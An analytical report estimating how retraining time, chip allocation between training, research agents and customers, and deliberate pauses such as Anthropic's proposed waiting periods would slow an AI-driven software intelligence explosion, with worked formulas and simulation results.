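| Developer | Final runs as a share of R&D computing | Customers' share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | not known | 40% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | 21% |
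| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | 5% |

The estimates of final runs' share of R&D spending are rough. Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of each run from its estimated FLOP, an assumed utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without its video models. But final runs were a minority of R&D spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

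These are shares of spending, which are close to shares of chip time. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during experiments. If experiments reached half the utilization of final runs, the 9.6% of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would be about 17% of the FLOP.

A yearly average also doesn't show how many chips a training run takes while it lasts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, starting around May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 midway through the run. The run would then have used between a fifth and a half of the fleet, counting the chips that served customers as part of the fleet.

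A smaller final training run doesn't necessarily free chips for other work. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but took more compute to develop, including experiments. Its reason is that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

None of these figures shows how much computing went to automated researchers. In 2024 the amount was probably tiny, but it has grown very fast. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If that is the price a customer would pay, and half of it is profit margin, the other half would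 pay for about 240 H100s running around the clock at $2 an hour each. A thousand researchers with bills that high would use $8.4 billion of agents' work a year at customer prices, about a sixth of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026.

Luke Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. If that use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. No company's stock of chips grows nearly that fast, so within months OpenAI would have to take chips from other work, run its agents on much less computing power, or slow the growth in use.

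### How many agents a training run displaces

Since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running a model about 2, the chips that train a model on one token could run it for three. The size of the model cancels out, which leaves

agents displaced = 3 × training tokens ÷ (length of run in seconds × tokens per second per agent)

A training run on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days processes 2.3 million tokens a second. The same cluster could generate about 7 million tokens a second, enough for about 139,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. Working around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as about 580,000 full-time employees.

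A training run takes less chip time from research only if it uses fewer FLOP. Using more chips finishes the run sooner but doesn't reduce the agent-days lost. A 50-day run on twice the chips displaces twice as many agents (278,000) for half as long, which is still about 14 million agent-days.

The formula gives very different results for the two runs described earlier. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 67 days displaced about 162,000 agents, or ten per chip. Training Microsoft AI's base model on 30 trillion tokens in 21 days displaced about a million, or 120 per chip. Microsoft's agents would take less compute to run because its model has far fewer active parameters.

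Chips are usually less well utilized when they run agents than when they train, but all these counts are based on equal utilization. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. If utilization were a third as high, the same chips would run 46,000 agents instead of 139,000.

The difference comes partly from memory. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it works efficiently only if many agents share each fetch. But each agent's context, the text it is working with, also takes up memory, which limits how many agents can share a fetch. Jason Li, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore rates chips by their memory and connections to one another as well as by FLOP per second.

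By that measure, recent chips have improved much more in their capacity to run agents than in computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) compares that growth with a 2.6-fold growth in computing power. Each unit of computing power could thus run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, so using it for training means giving up more agents than before. But that gain came from new hardware, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to get any further gain from software.

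The count also leaves out reading. An agent working on a large program reads far more than it writes, and each new token it reads also takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. If an agent read ten new tokens for every one it wrote, the cluster could support only about 13,000 agents at full utilization. But an agent waiting for an experiment to finish uses almost no computing power, so the developer can have many more agents than it can run at once.

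Finally, the AI researchers needn't use the model being trained. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's chip production from 2025 to 2027 could support. Its estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro are 11 to 57 times as large as those for the most capable models. A developer could give routine work to a small model and keep the large one for hard decisions. The figure of 139,000 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and even the order of magnitude depends on what the agents do.

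### Taking turns or running both at once

Suppose that each generation of models needs research that would take the whole fleet of chips 100 days and a training run that would take it 25. Training then uses a fifth of the chip time, which is towards the upper end of the measured shares. If the developer switches all its chips back and forth between research and training, a new generation arrives every 125 days.

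The developer can also do both at once. If a share s of the chips trains the next model, then

training time = 25 ÷ s

research time = 100 ÷ (1 − s)

The cycle takes as long as the slower of the two. Both take 125 days when s is 20%. Overlapping them saves no time in this case, because the chips have the same amount of work to do either way.

Overlap does make the findings used in each model older, because anything researchers discover during a run can't be used until the next one. With alternation, a model comes out 25 days after its research ends, and the findings used in it are 75 days old on average. With overlap, the research takes 125 days and the run that uses it takes another 125, so the findings are 187 days old on average when the model comes out. If research speed were proportional to chips, alternating would clearly be better.

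Research speed probably isn't proportional to chips. Agents working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and a developer with fewer chips would drop its least promising experiments first. Suppose that speed grows only with the square root of the chips. Research then takes 100 ÷ √(1 − s) days, and the two times are equal when

16s² + s − 1 = 0

which gives s = 22%. The cycle falls to 113 days. Giving up 22% of its chips slows research by only 12%, while alternation stops it completely for 25 days out of every 125.

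The 12-day saving has a drawback, because the findings are still about 170 days old on average. Which schedule is better depends on how much each generation speeds up research. With alternation, each model learns from research done by its immediate predecessor, while with overlap the newest findings it learns from come from two generations back. Suppose each cycle's research adds a fixed percentage of the research speed during that cycle to the speed of the model that uses it. Research speed then grows faster with overlap if the percentage is below about 12%, and faster with alternation if it is higher. At 100%, the growth rate would be about 30% higher with alternation.

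So the faster the feedback loop, the stronger the case for stopping research and using every chip for training. This would be hard in practice. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, spread across several data centres. A 25-day run on that many chips, at the speed Meta got from each chip, would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, data movement begins to reduce utilization at roughly that scale for a run this short.

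The best split also changes as AI speeds up the research. If better agents cut the research from 100 days to 25 while the training run still needs 25, alternating between the two produces a generation every 50 days. With overlap and the square-root rule, the best share for training rises to 62% and the cycle takes 40 days. Research is then four times as fast, but generations come only 2.8 times as often. A developer would then gain much more from reducing the FLOP in each run than it does today.

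### Whether research is short of chips or of labour

How much a training run slows research depends on how heavily the research relies on the chips the run uses. The evidence is mostly researchers' guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) collects several, including one that a tenfold cut in computing would slow researchers by only 40%. That guess implies that research speed is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power 0.22. In the article's own formula, which gives labour and experiments equal weight, increasing both by the same factor raises speed by that factor to the power 0.6. The table applies several powers to the original example of 100 days of research and 25 of training.

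| Research speed grows with | Best share for training | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| chips | 20.0% | 125 days |
| chips to the power 0.6 | 21.6% | 116 days |
| square root of chips | 22.1% | 113 days |
| chips to the power 0.22 | 23.6% | 106 days |
| nothing (chips make no difference) | 25.0% | 100 days |

The answer hardly affects the best share for training, although it does affect the length of the cycle. The guess of 0.22 is probably too low for automated research, because the people who made it were thinking of human teams. A human team that loses its chips loses experiments but keeps its staff, while a developer with automated researchers may lose some experiments and some researchers.

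The developer must then divide the research chips between agents and experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, agents should get half the chips. If labour has a weight of 30%, they should get 30%. A moderate mistake has a small effect, since splitting the chips evenly when agents should have had 30% reduces the combined research effort by about 8%. But with equal weights, leaving only 5% of the chips for experiments would reduce the effort by more than half.

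The people who expect the largest gains from automation think labour is the scarcer input. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, argue that abundant labour can make up for limited computing, because more thought lets researchers run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, and waste fewer on bugs. They estimate that AI matching the best human researchers, in large numbers and at high speed, would make progress 417 times as fast. Past growth in computing also lends this view some support, because software kept improving without an increase in experiments nearly as large as a frontier run. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points out that these may be the most important experiments, and that developers couldn't run more of them because frontier runs grew along with their fleets of chips.

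The same article cites a survey of other researchers that produced much lower figures. Five AI researchers imagined that each human researcher had been replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour with the same chips. Their estimates of the resulting speed-up in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, a fivefold speed-up means that software improves ten times as fast, so each doubling of labour speeds up software progress by only about a quarter. These guesses are rough, since the researchers arrived at 14 instead of 5 when they estimated each source of gain separately.

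Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are even more sceptical, doubting that a software intelligence explosion would get past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. A common reason for such doubts is that chips for experiments are scarce. If no amount of thinking can replace certain experiments, adding agents eventually stops helping. The equal-weight formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing.

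Company accounts also offer evidence about these weights, because under the same type of formula, a company gets the most research for its money by spending on each input in proportion to its weight. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. After subtracting the estimated cost of their final runs, computing makes up about 70% of the total for both. Excluding staff who don't do research would raise computing's share further. This suggests that labour's weight is 30% or less. But a company can't always hire as many good researchers as it would like, so the accounts may understate what extra labour would be worth.

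The NanoGPT speedrun also used far more chips for the agents' experiments than for running the agents. In Prime Intellect's two-week test, experiments continuously occupied roughly 20 chips per agent, although each agent may have run several sessions at once. By comparison, one chip in the 20-trillion-token example could run about four agents if the model had a trillion parameters. If each of the 139,000 displaced agents needed 20 chips for experiments, together they would need nearly 3 million, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

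So a developer probably wouldn't use all the chips from a cancelled run for agents. Training the same trillion-parameter model takes about 83 million H100-hours, enough for a hundred experiments at a hundredth of the run's size, or about 60 million trials as small as those in Prime Intellect's test. Losing the larger experiments would probably matter more, because methods that work on tiny models often work less well on big ones.

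OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents help its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably lag behind those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. On balance, experiments look like the scarcer input once agents are plentiful. If so, the developer should shift chips from agents to experiments as better software reduces the number of chips each agent needs.

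### Customers want the same chips

Serving customers takes up a large and growing share of the chips. At OpenAI, it rose from about a quarter of computing spending in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. If half of the chips in the scheduling example served customers, the best overlapping cycle under the square-root rule would lengthen from 113 days to 169.

A developer could take back the chips that serve customers, but those customers help pay for all of its computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Demand is also rising quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing before long, especially for agents that work with long contexts, and thought it would push up the price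 of the best models. At higher prices, a company gives up more revenue for each chip it keeps for its own research.

A company that believed its automated researchers were about to improve very quickly might accept that loss, at least for a few months. It could also keep its customers but serve them with smaller models, which would free existing chips for research and training.

Renting chips from others has the same effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI. It has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. In the scheduling example, a quarter more chips would shorten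 the cycle from 113 days to 100.

A single developer's stock of chips can therefore change over a few months even though the world's stock may be nearly fixed. The room for such deals will shrink if the leading companies keep growing faster than the industry. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would hold about 80% within five years, leaving few chips for them to rent from others.

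## Simulations of the feedback loop with retraining included

The scheduling examples above take the speed of research as given, but in a feedback loop, research improves models and better models speed up research. Researchers describe this loop with growth equations from economics, and a few have added retraining. Their estimates of its effect range from almost none to more than tripling the time progress takes. The estimates differ mostly because of how long the first training run lasts and how strongly research responds to better models.

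### The growth equation

The usual starting point is semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Research effort produces new ideas, and each idea makes the next one harder to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* applies the theory to AI software:

growth rate of S = constant × effort^λ ÷ S^β

effort = labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

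Here S is software efficiency and α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly easy discoveries run out.

Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to S. If the chips for experiments stay fixed, the equation reduces to

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

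Progress accelerates if λα is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The article's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. With these values, doubling S doubles the labour, which speeds up research by 23%, but it also makes discoveries harder to find, which slows research by 16%. The net gain is about 3.5% per doubling, so the pace of progress would double only after 20 doublings of S. The earlier figure of five doublings for n assumes better returns, typical of the cases in which progress accelerates. The article puts the chance of any acceleration at about 60%.

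In this equation, labour rises as soon as S does, which leaves no time for retraining. Under this assumption, if an automated researcher finds a better optimizer in the morning, every automated researcher is more productive by the afternoon.

### Old compute and new methods

Many forecasting models make the same simplification when they calculate capability. They multiply today's software efficiency by all the training compute a developer has ever used:

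E = C × S

where E is effective compute and C is the accumulated FLOP. The 2023 model described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* works this way, as do Epoch AI's GATE model and the standard version of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool from the group that wrote *AI 2027*. If S doubles overnight, E doubles overnight too, as though the developer had repeated every past run with the new method at no cost.

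This does little harm in a forecast that covers decades, because new runs keep replacing old ones, but it matters more when the forecast covers a short period. The best guess in the 2023 article was that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that can do practically all cognitive work as well as a professional. A few months of retraining would take up a large part of that year.

A newer variant of the AI Futures Model applies software efficiency only to compute that the developer uses from now on:

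dE/dt = T × S

where T is the training FLOP per day. An improvement makes tomorrow's training more valuable but leaves yesterday's as it was. The growth rate of capability is h = T × S ÷ E, and differentiating its logarithm gives

growth rate of h = growth rate of T + growth rate of S − h

With a fixed stock of chips, T doesn't grow. Capability growth therefore speeds up whenever it is slower than software growth and slows down whenever it is faster, so the two rates converge. Without feedback from capability to research, the lag then settles at a fixed length.

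### A lag of 36 days

Suppose a developer's first model took 100 days to train. The whole cluster then goes on training, and software efficiency doubles every 30 days whatever the model can do. Measured in days of the cluster's work at the original efficiency, capability after t days is

E = 100 + (30 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/30) − 1)

The table compares the growth in capability with software efficiency, which is how much capability would have grown if the developer could upgrade the first run without retraining. The lag is how long ago software efficiency passed capability's current level.

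| Day | Software efficiency | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1.4 | 14 days |
| 60 | 4 | 2.3 | 24 days |
| 90 | 8 | 4.0 | 30 days |
| 120 | 16 | 7.5 | 33 days |
| 180 | 64 | 28 | 35 days |
| 360 | 4,096 | 1,773 | 36 days |

Capability grows by 1% a day at first, because a day of training adds little to the 100 days already in the model. By day 90 it grows by 2.0% a day, close to software's 2.3%, and the lag soon stops increasing. The formula E = C × S would exaggerate progress even more than the table suggests, since it also multiplies the new training by the latest efficiency. It gives a gain of 15-fold after 90 days and 179-fold after 180.

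The final lag is ln(g × L) ÷ g, where g is the growth rate of software and L is the length of the first run. The lag is zero when L is 1/g, which is 43 days here and is also the best run length in the deadline calculation. A 100-day run leaves the developer with a lot of capability from training at the old efficiency, and new training takes time to outweigh it. If the first run had taken less than 43 days, capability would grow faster than software for a while.

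The variant optimistically treats training as a single endless run, so a new method improves the current weights from the day of its discovery. Suppose instead that the developer trains one model after another from random weights, taking 43 days for each and fixing the methods at the start of each run. Every model then has only 37% of the effective compute that continuous training would have reached by the same date. The lag rises to about 80 days when a model comes out, and averages about 100 days because the developer keeps using the model until the next one is ready.

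### What feedback adds

The table leaves out how a late model affects research on its successor. On day 90 the model is half as capable as it would have been if upgrades needed no retraining. With the median values given earlier, halving effective labour slows research by 19%.

The developer loses 36 days in total without feedback, but loses time at every stage of the acceleration when feedback is included. The delay with feedback is therefore better expressed as a multiple of the whole period than as a number of days.

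### Forethought's spreadsheets

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on retraining, estimated that multiple with two spreadsheets. Both start with an AI that can do all AI research, trained with 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The same cluster is then used to improve the AI. In one spreadsheet, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous training, which adds effective compute according to the flow equation. The AI workforce's productivity rises in proportion to the model's effective compute. The other spreadsheet has no retraining, and every improvement in the algorithms immediately makes the workforce more productive.

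Both spreadsheets run until capability becomes infinite. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen, but the equations have no upper limit, so the date they reach infinity is a convenient end point. The table gives the months to that point for several values of n. The initial doubling time is how long software efficiency would take to double if the workforce never improved.

| n | Initial doubling time | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
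|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Including retraining in the simulations multiplies the time the explosion takes by 3 to 3.5 when the first training run lasts 100 days, and by 2 to 2.5 when it lasts 30. With a 100-day first run, the explosion takes at least ten months unless software progress accelerates extremely quickly. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or the improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

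The article describes the parameter in the left-hand column in two incompatible ways. With the results for 100-day runs, it is the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, which is the definition of n used here. With the results for 30-day runs, it is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. A high value would mean a slow explosion under the first description and a fast one under the second. The explosions with high values are the slow ones, and the times without retraining are the same in both sets of results, so the first description must be right. Converting between the two measures also supports this. If software doubles 1.3, 1.5, 2 or 3 times for each doubling of research, n is 4.3, 3, 2 or 1.5 respectively.

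The article also overstates how fast capability grows. The text states that effective compute rises 100-fold in 200 days, but the accompanying table shows it rising from 10^29 to 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 13-fold. Solving the equations for n = 3 gives 1.6-fold growth after 60 days, 2.6-fold after 100 and 13-fold after 200, all very close to the table. Capability doesn't reach 100 times its starting level until about day 285.

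Forethought's spreadsheets with and without retraining start at the same pace, 35 days to double software with a fixed workforce when n is 3, even though the one without retraining is supposed to use all the chips for research. The threefold delay therefore includes the wait for training but not the slowdown from giving up half the chips. If research went twice as fast with twice the chips, the delay would be about sixfold.

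The two spreadsheets are also extremes, because some improvements need retraining and others don't. The true delay should be between zero and the figures in the table, depending on how much progress comes from each kind.

### The end point and the shortest possible generation

The delay is about as large for more modest end points as it is for infinity, so choosing infinity does little to distort the comparison. This table shows solutions to the same equations for n = 3 and a 100-day first run.

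| Capability relative to the start | No retraining | With retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 64 days | 186 days | 2.9 |
| 100 times | 94 days | 285 days | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times | 108 days | 347 days | 3.2 |
| 1 million times | 119 days | 427 days | 3.6 |

In the exact solution, capability becomes infinite after 120 days without retraining and 454 days with it. The spreadsheets give slightly longer times, 5 and 16 months, probably because they advance in steps while the exact solution compounds continuously.

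A more basic problem is that new methods enter training instantly in these equations, however fast progress becomes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens when each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, which he calls the generation time. If a generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total after a year is finite, however large the additions are. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a certain date only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit before that date.

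Even with a fixed generation time, capability can grow faster than any exponential. But if each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential once the generation time can't fall any further, and later levels off as software approaches its limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a plausible course for an intelligence explosion, and notes that training time would probably stop falling at some point.

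The effect of this on the spreadsheet results depends on the minimum generation time. In the solution for n = 3, the doubling time of capability doesn't fall to five days until five weeks before the end, when capability is about 200,000 times its starting level. A minimum of a few days would therefore affect only the last few weeks. If each generation took at least a month, the equations would become unreliable much sooner, because capability starts doubling faster than once a month after about eight months, when it is only 30 times its starting level.

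Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These figures would help settle which case applies, but developers now publish very few of them.

### Why the delay is more than 20%

Forethought attributes the gap between these results and the 20% from its n + 1 argument to that argument's assumption that training runs have already become much shorter by the time software progress is this fast. In the spreadsheets, the developer still starts with a model that took 100 days to train. After 60 days, software is more than three times as efficient, but effective compute has risen by only 60%.

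The results for 30-day runs support this explanation, and even shorter runs continue the pattern. For n = 3, a 10-day first run delays the end point by about a third, which matches the n + 1 argument. The exact match is partly luck, because a five-day first run causes no delay. A developer that keeps half its chips on training soon uses far more compute to train its current model than it used for a first model trained in only five days.

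The delay is also large because the spreadsheets make research speed proportional to workforce productivity, so a model half as capable as it might have been halves the pace of research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the same shortfall in capability slows research by only 19%, because researchers duplicate work and depend on experiments.

The assumed returns to research labour matter as much as the length of the first training run. With n = 5, software that initially doubles once a month, a 100-day first run and half the chips on training, the equations reach their end point in 7 months without retraining. Retraining lengthens this fourfold, to 28 months, if research speed is proportional to labour, but only 1.7-fold, to 12 months, if doubling labour speeds up research by 23%. n stays at 5 in the second case only if discoveries get harder to find more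 slowly than in the first.

The published figures of two to three and a half times therefore look high for a developer whose research depends heavily on experiments. Even so, a 1.7-fold delay is much more than 20%, so retraining would considerably slow a sudden takeover of research by AI under either assumption.

Training from scratch would increase the delay again. Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet in which the developer has to retrain every new model from scratch, but Forethought's article doesn't report the results. In the earlier example without feedback, switching from continuous training to training from scratch more than doubled the delay.

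### Simulations in which training keeps pace

The later article, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses the n + 1 argument directly. Its simulation calculates each doubling time from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^x

where x is β − λα, so x is negative when progress accelerates. To include retraining, the simulation replaces x with

x ÷ (1 + |x|)

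If n is 5, x is −1/5 and becomes −1/6, so the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five. The same formula applies when progress slows down. Developers then have time for longer training runs, which make up for some of the lost pace.

The model also caps software at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level when AI takes over the research. Returns to research fall steadily as software approaches this limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* samples thousands of combinations of parameters and reports how often the simulation compresses several years of AI progress at recent rates into a much shorter time.

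| Progress | Within | No retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Including retraining makes almost no difference and, if anything, makes extreme outcomes slightly more likely. Some of the gap may be chance, since the article's main results, also without retraining, are 57% and 18%, compared with 56% and 17% in this comparison. But the retraining formula could also produce a small increase near the ceiling. Once returns have fallen to a tenth of their median starting value, each doubling takes only 1.6 times as long as the one before with retraining, compared with 4.6 times without it. Under the retraining formula, no doubling can take more than twice as long as the one before. It is hard to believe that longer training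 runs could compensate so well for a shortage of new ideas, so the slight increase is probably best ignored.

The more important limitation is that the article never specifies how long the first training run takes. It instead counts training time as part of its estimate of how much AI initially speeds up research, which has a median of eightfold. It assumes that training efficiency doubled about every six months before the speed-up, so an eightfold increase would cut the doubling time to about 23 days, and efficiency would double four times during a three-month run. If developers had not shortened their runs in advance, the initial speed-up would have to be smaller than the sampled values, or the simulation would have to begin with a lag like the one in the spreadsheets. The results are therefore informative about a gradual transition but of little use for understanding a sudden one.

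### A tenfold cut in compute

Simulations with the flow version of the AI Futures Model give another measure of how much progress depends on training compute. They compare two companies that reach the same level of capability. One keeps its chips and staff fixed from then on. The other loses nine tenths of its chips and cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs by the same proportion. The second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

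The older formula, E = C × S, can't represent such a cut properly. Reducing C tenfold would make the company's best model instantly less capable, although the company still has the weights. Leaving C unchanged would let every new discovery improve old training runs that the company could no longer repeat. The simulation would then miss most of the damage and show progress slowing by about half at most.

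In the flow version, the cut leaves the existing model's capability unchanged but immediately slows capability growth tenfold. Growth then recovers as better software makes up for the missing chips. If only training lost its chips and software kept doubling every 30 days, capability growth would return to half its old rate after 95 days. The company would end up 100 days behind, which is how long software would take to improve tenfold.

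The company in the simulations doesn't recover so well, because it also loses experiments and automated researchers. It needs more efficient software than its rival to reach the same capability with fewer chips, and efficient software is harder to improve. If the cut directly reduces research effort by a factor f, the overall slowdown N satisfies

N = f × (10 ÷ N)^β

The term 10 ÷ N is how much more efficient the company's software has to be at each level of capability. When β is close to zero, N is close to f, so only the loss of research effort matters. When β is very large, the company can't compensate with better software, and N approaches ten.

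For example, if research effort falls fourfold and β is 0.8, the slowdown is sixfold, the same as the simulations' median. Cutting only the training compute would slow progress by a factor of 2.8, and cutting only the research by 2.2. If a tenfold cut would slow research by 40%, the researchers' guess from the previous section, the combined slowdown would still be 3.7-fold. So even if research needs few chips, progress depends on a steady supply of them for training.

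The estimate changes little with the capability level at which the cut happens. With the median parameters, the slowdown ranges from a factor of 5.2 to about 6. It is about fivefold if the company makes the cut two years before Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, and some comes from how strongly that progress depends on experiments. The modellers estimated this dependence by polling AI researchers.

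The simulations also assume a single endless training run, which favours the company with fewer chips. If some advances required starting again from random weights, that company would have to rebuild the model's effective compute at a tenth of the speed, so the real slowdown could be somewhat greater than sixfold.

This is a different quantity from the delay caused by retraining, since both companies in the comparison have to train their models. But it makes moving chips from training to research a less attractive way to reduce that delay, because a developer that did so would have to find correspondingly better software just to keep its models improving at the same rate.

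### If software needs growing compute

All of these models allow software to keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume instead that investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. The time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this implies that the time horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute.

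Their model excludes a software intelligence explosion from the outset. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress would slow for lack of compute, and there would be no acceleration for retraining to limit. Whitfill and colleagues also report experimental evidence that fits the theory, but describe it as limited. Historical data can't settle the question, because the supply of chips has never stood still while research labour grew rapidly.

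## What deliberate delays show about the effect of lag

In late 2026 Anthropic began deliberately slowing its own development, and its chief executive proposed a law that would slow its competitors too. Modellers then estimated how much time these delays would add. Their estimates are relevant to retraining because they distinguish a single delay from a recurring one. Starting one training run late hardly slows progress, but a wait that applies to every new model adds more delay with each generation.

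### Anthropic's delays and the proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken towards them. One principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. No safety or security incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

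Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The proposed legal version would last longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities".

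### The estimates

The AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, responded the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates for two milestones: full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

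| Delay | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The pretraining delay has a far smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

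The two sets of figures agree well, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same model. Lifland's figures for the legal wait also depend on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A law limited to significantly more capable models would let developers use smaller updates immediately, so it would probably delay progress less.

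### Research continues with the previous model

A simple way to estimate the effect of a wait is to multiply its length by the number of models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a critical response to the essay. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control and that no progress happens during the waits, so six waits of 14 days add 84 days. He means this as a generous estimate and thinks six generations may be too many.

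The estimate of 37 days is less than half of the 84 days spent waiting. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. Research that takes 14 days with the old model would then take 9.3 days with the new one, so the developer loses 4.7 days per wait, or about 28 days over six waits.

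These losses add up because each model arrives late and is then delayed again. Suppose each generation needs 100 days of research at the original speed, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and training takes no time. The table shows the day each model is ready.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 167 | 171 | 187 |
| Third | 211 | 220 | 251 |
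| Fifth | 260 | 279 | 330 |
| Eighth | 288 | 319 | 395 |

The first model isn't late, because the developer has no new model to hold back before then. With the 60-day wait, the second model is 20 days late and the eighth is 107 days late, nearly twice the wait itself, even though the developer never stopped its research.

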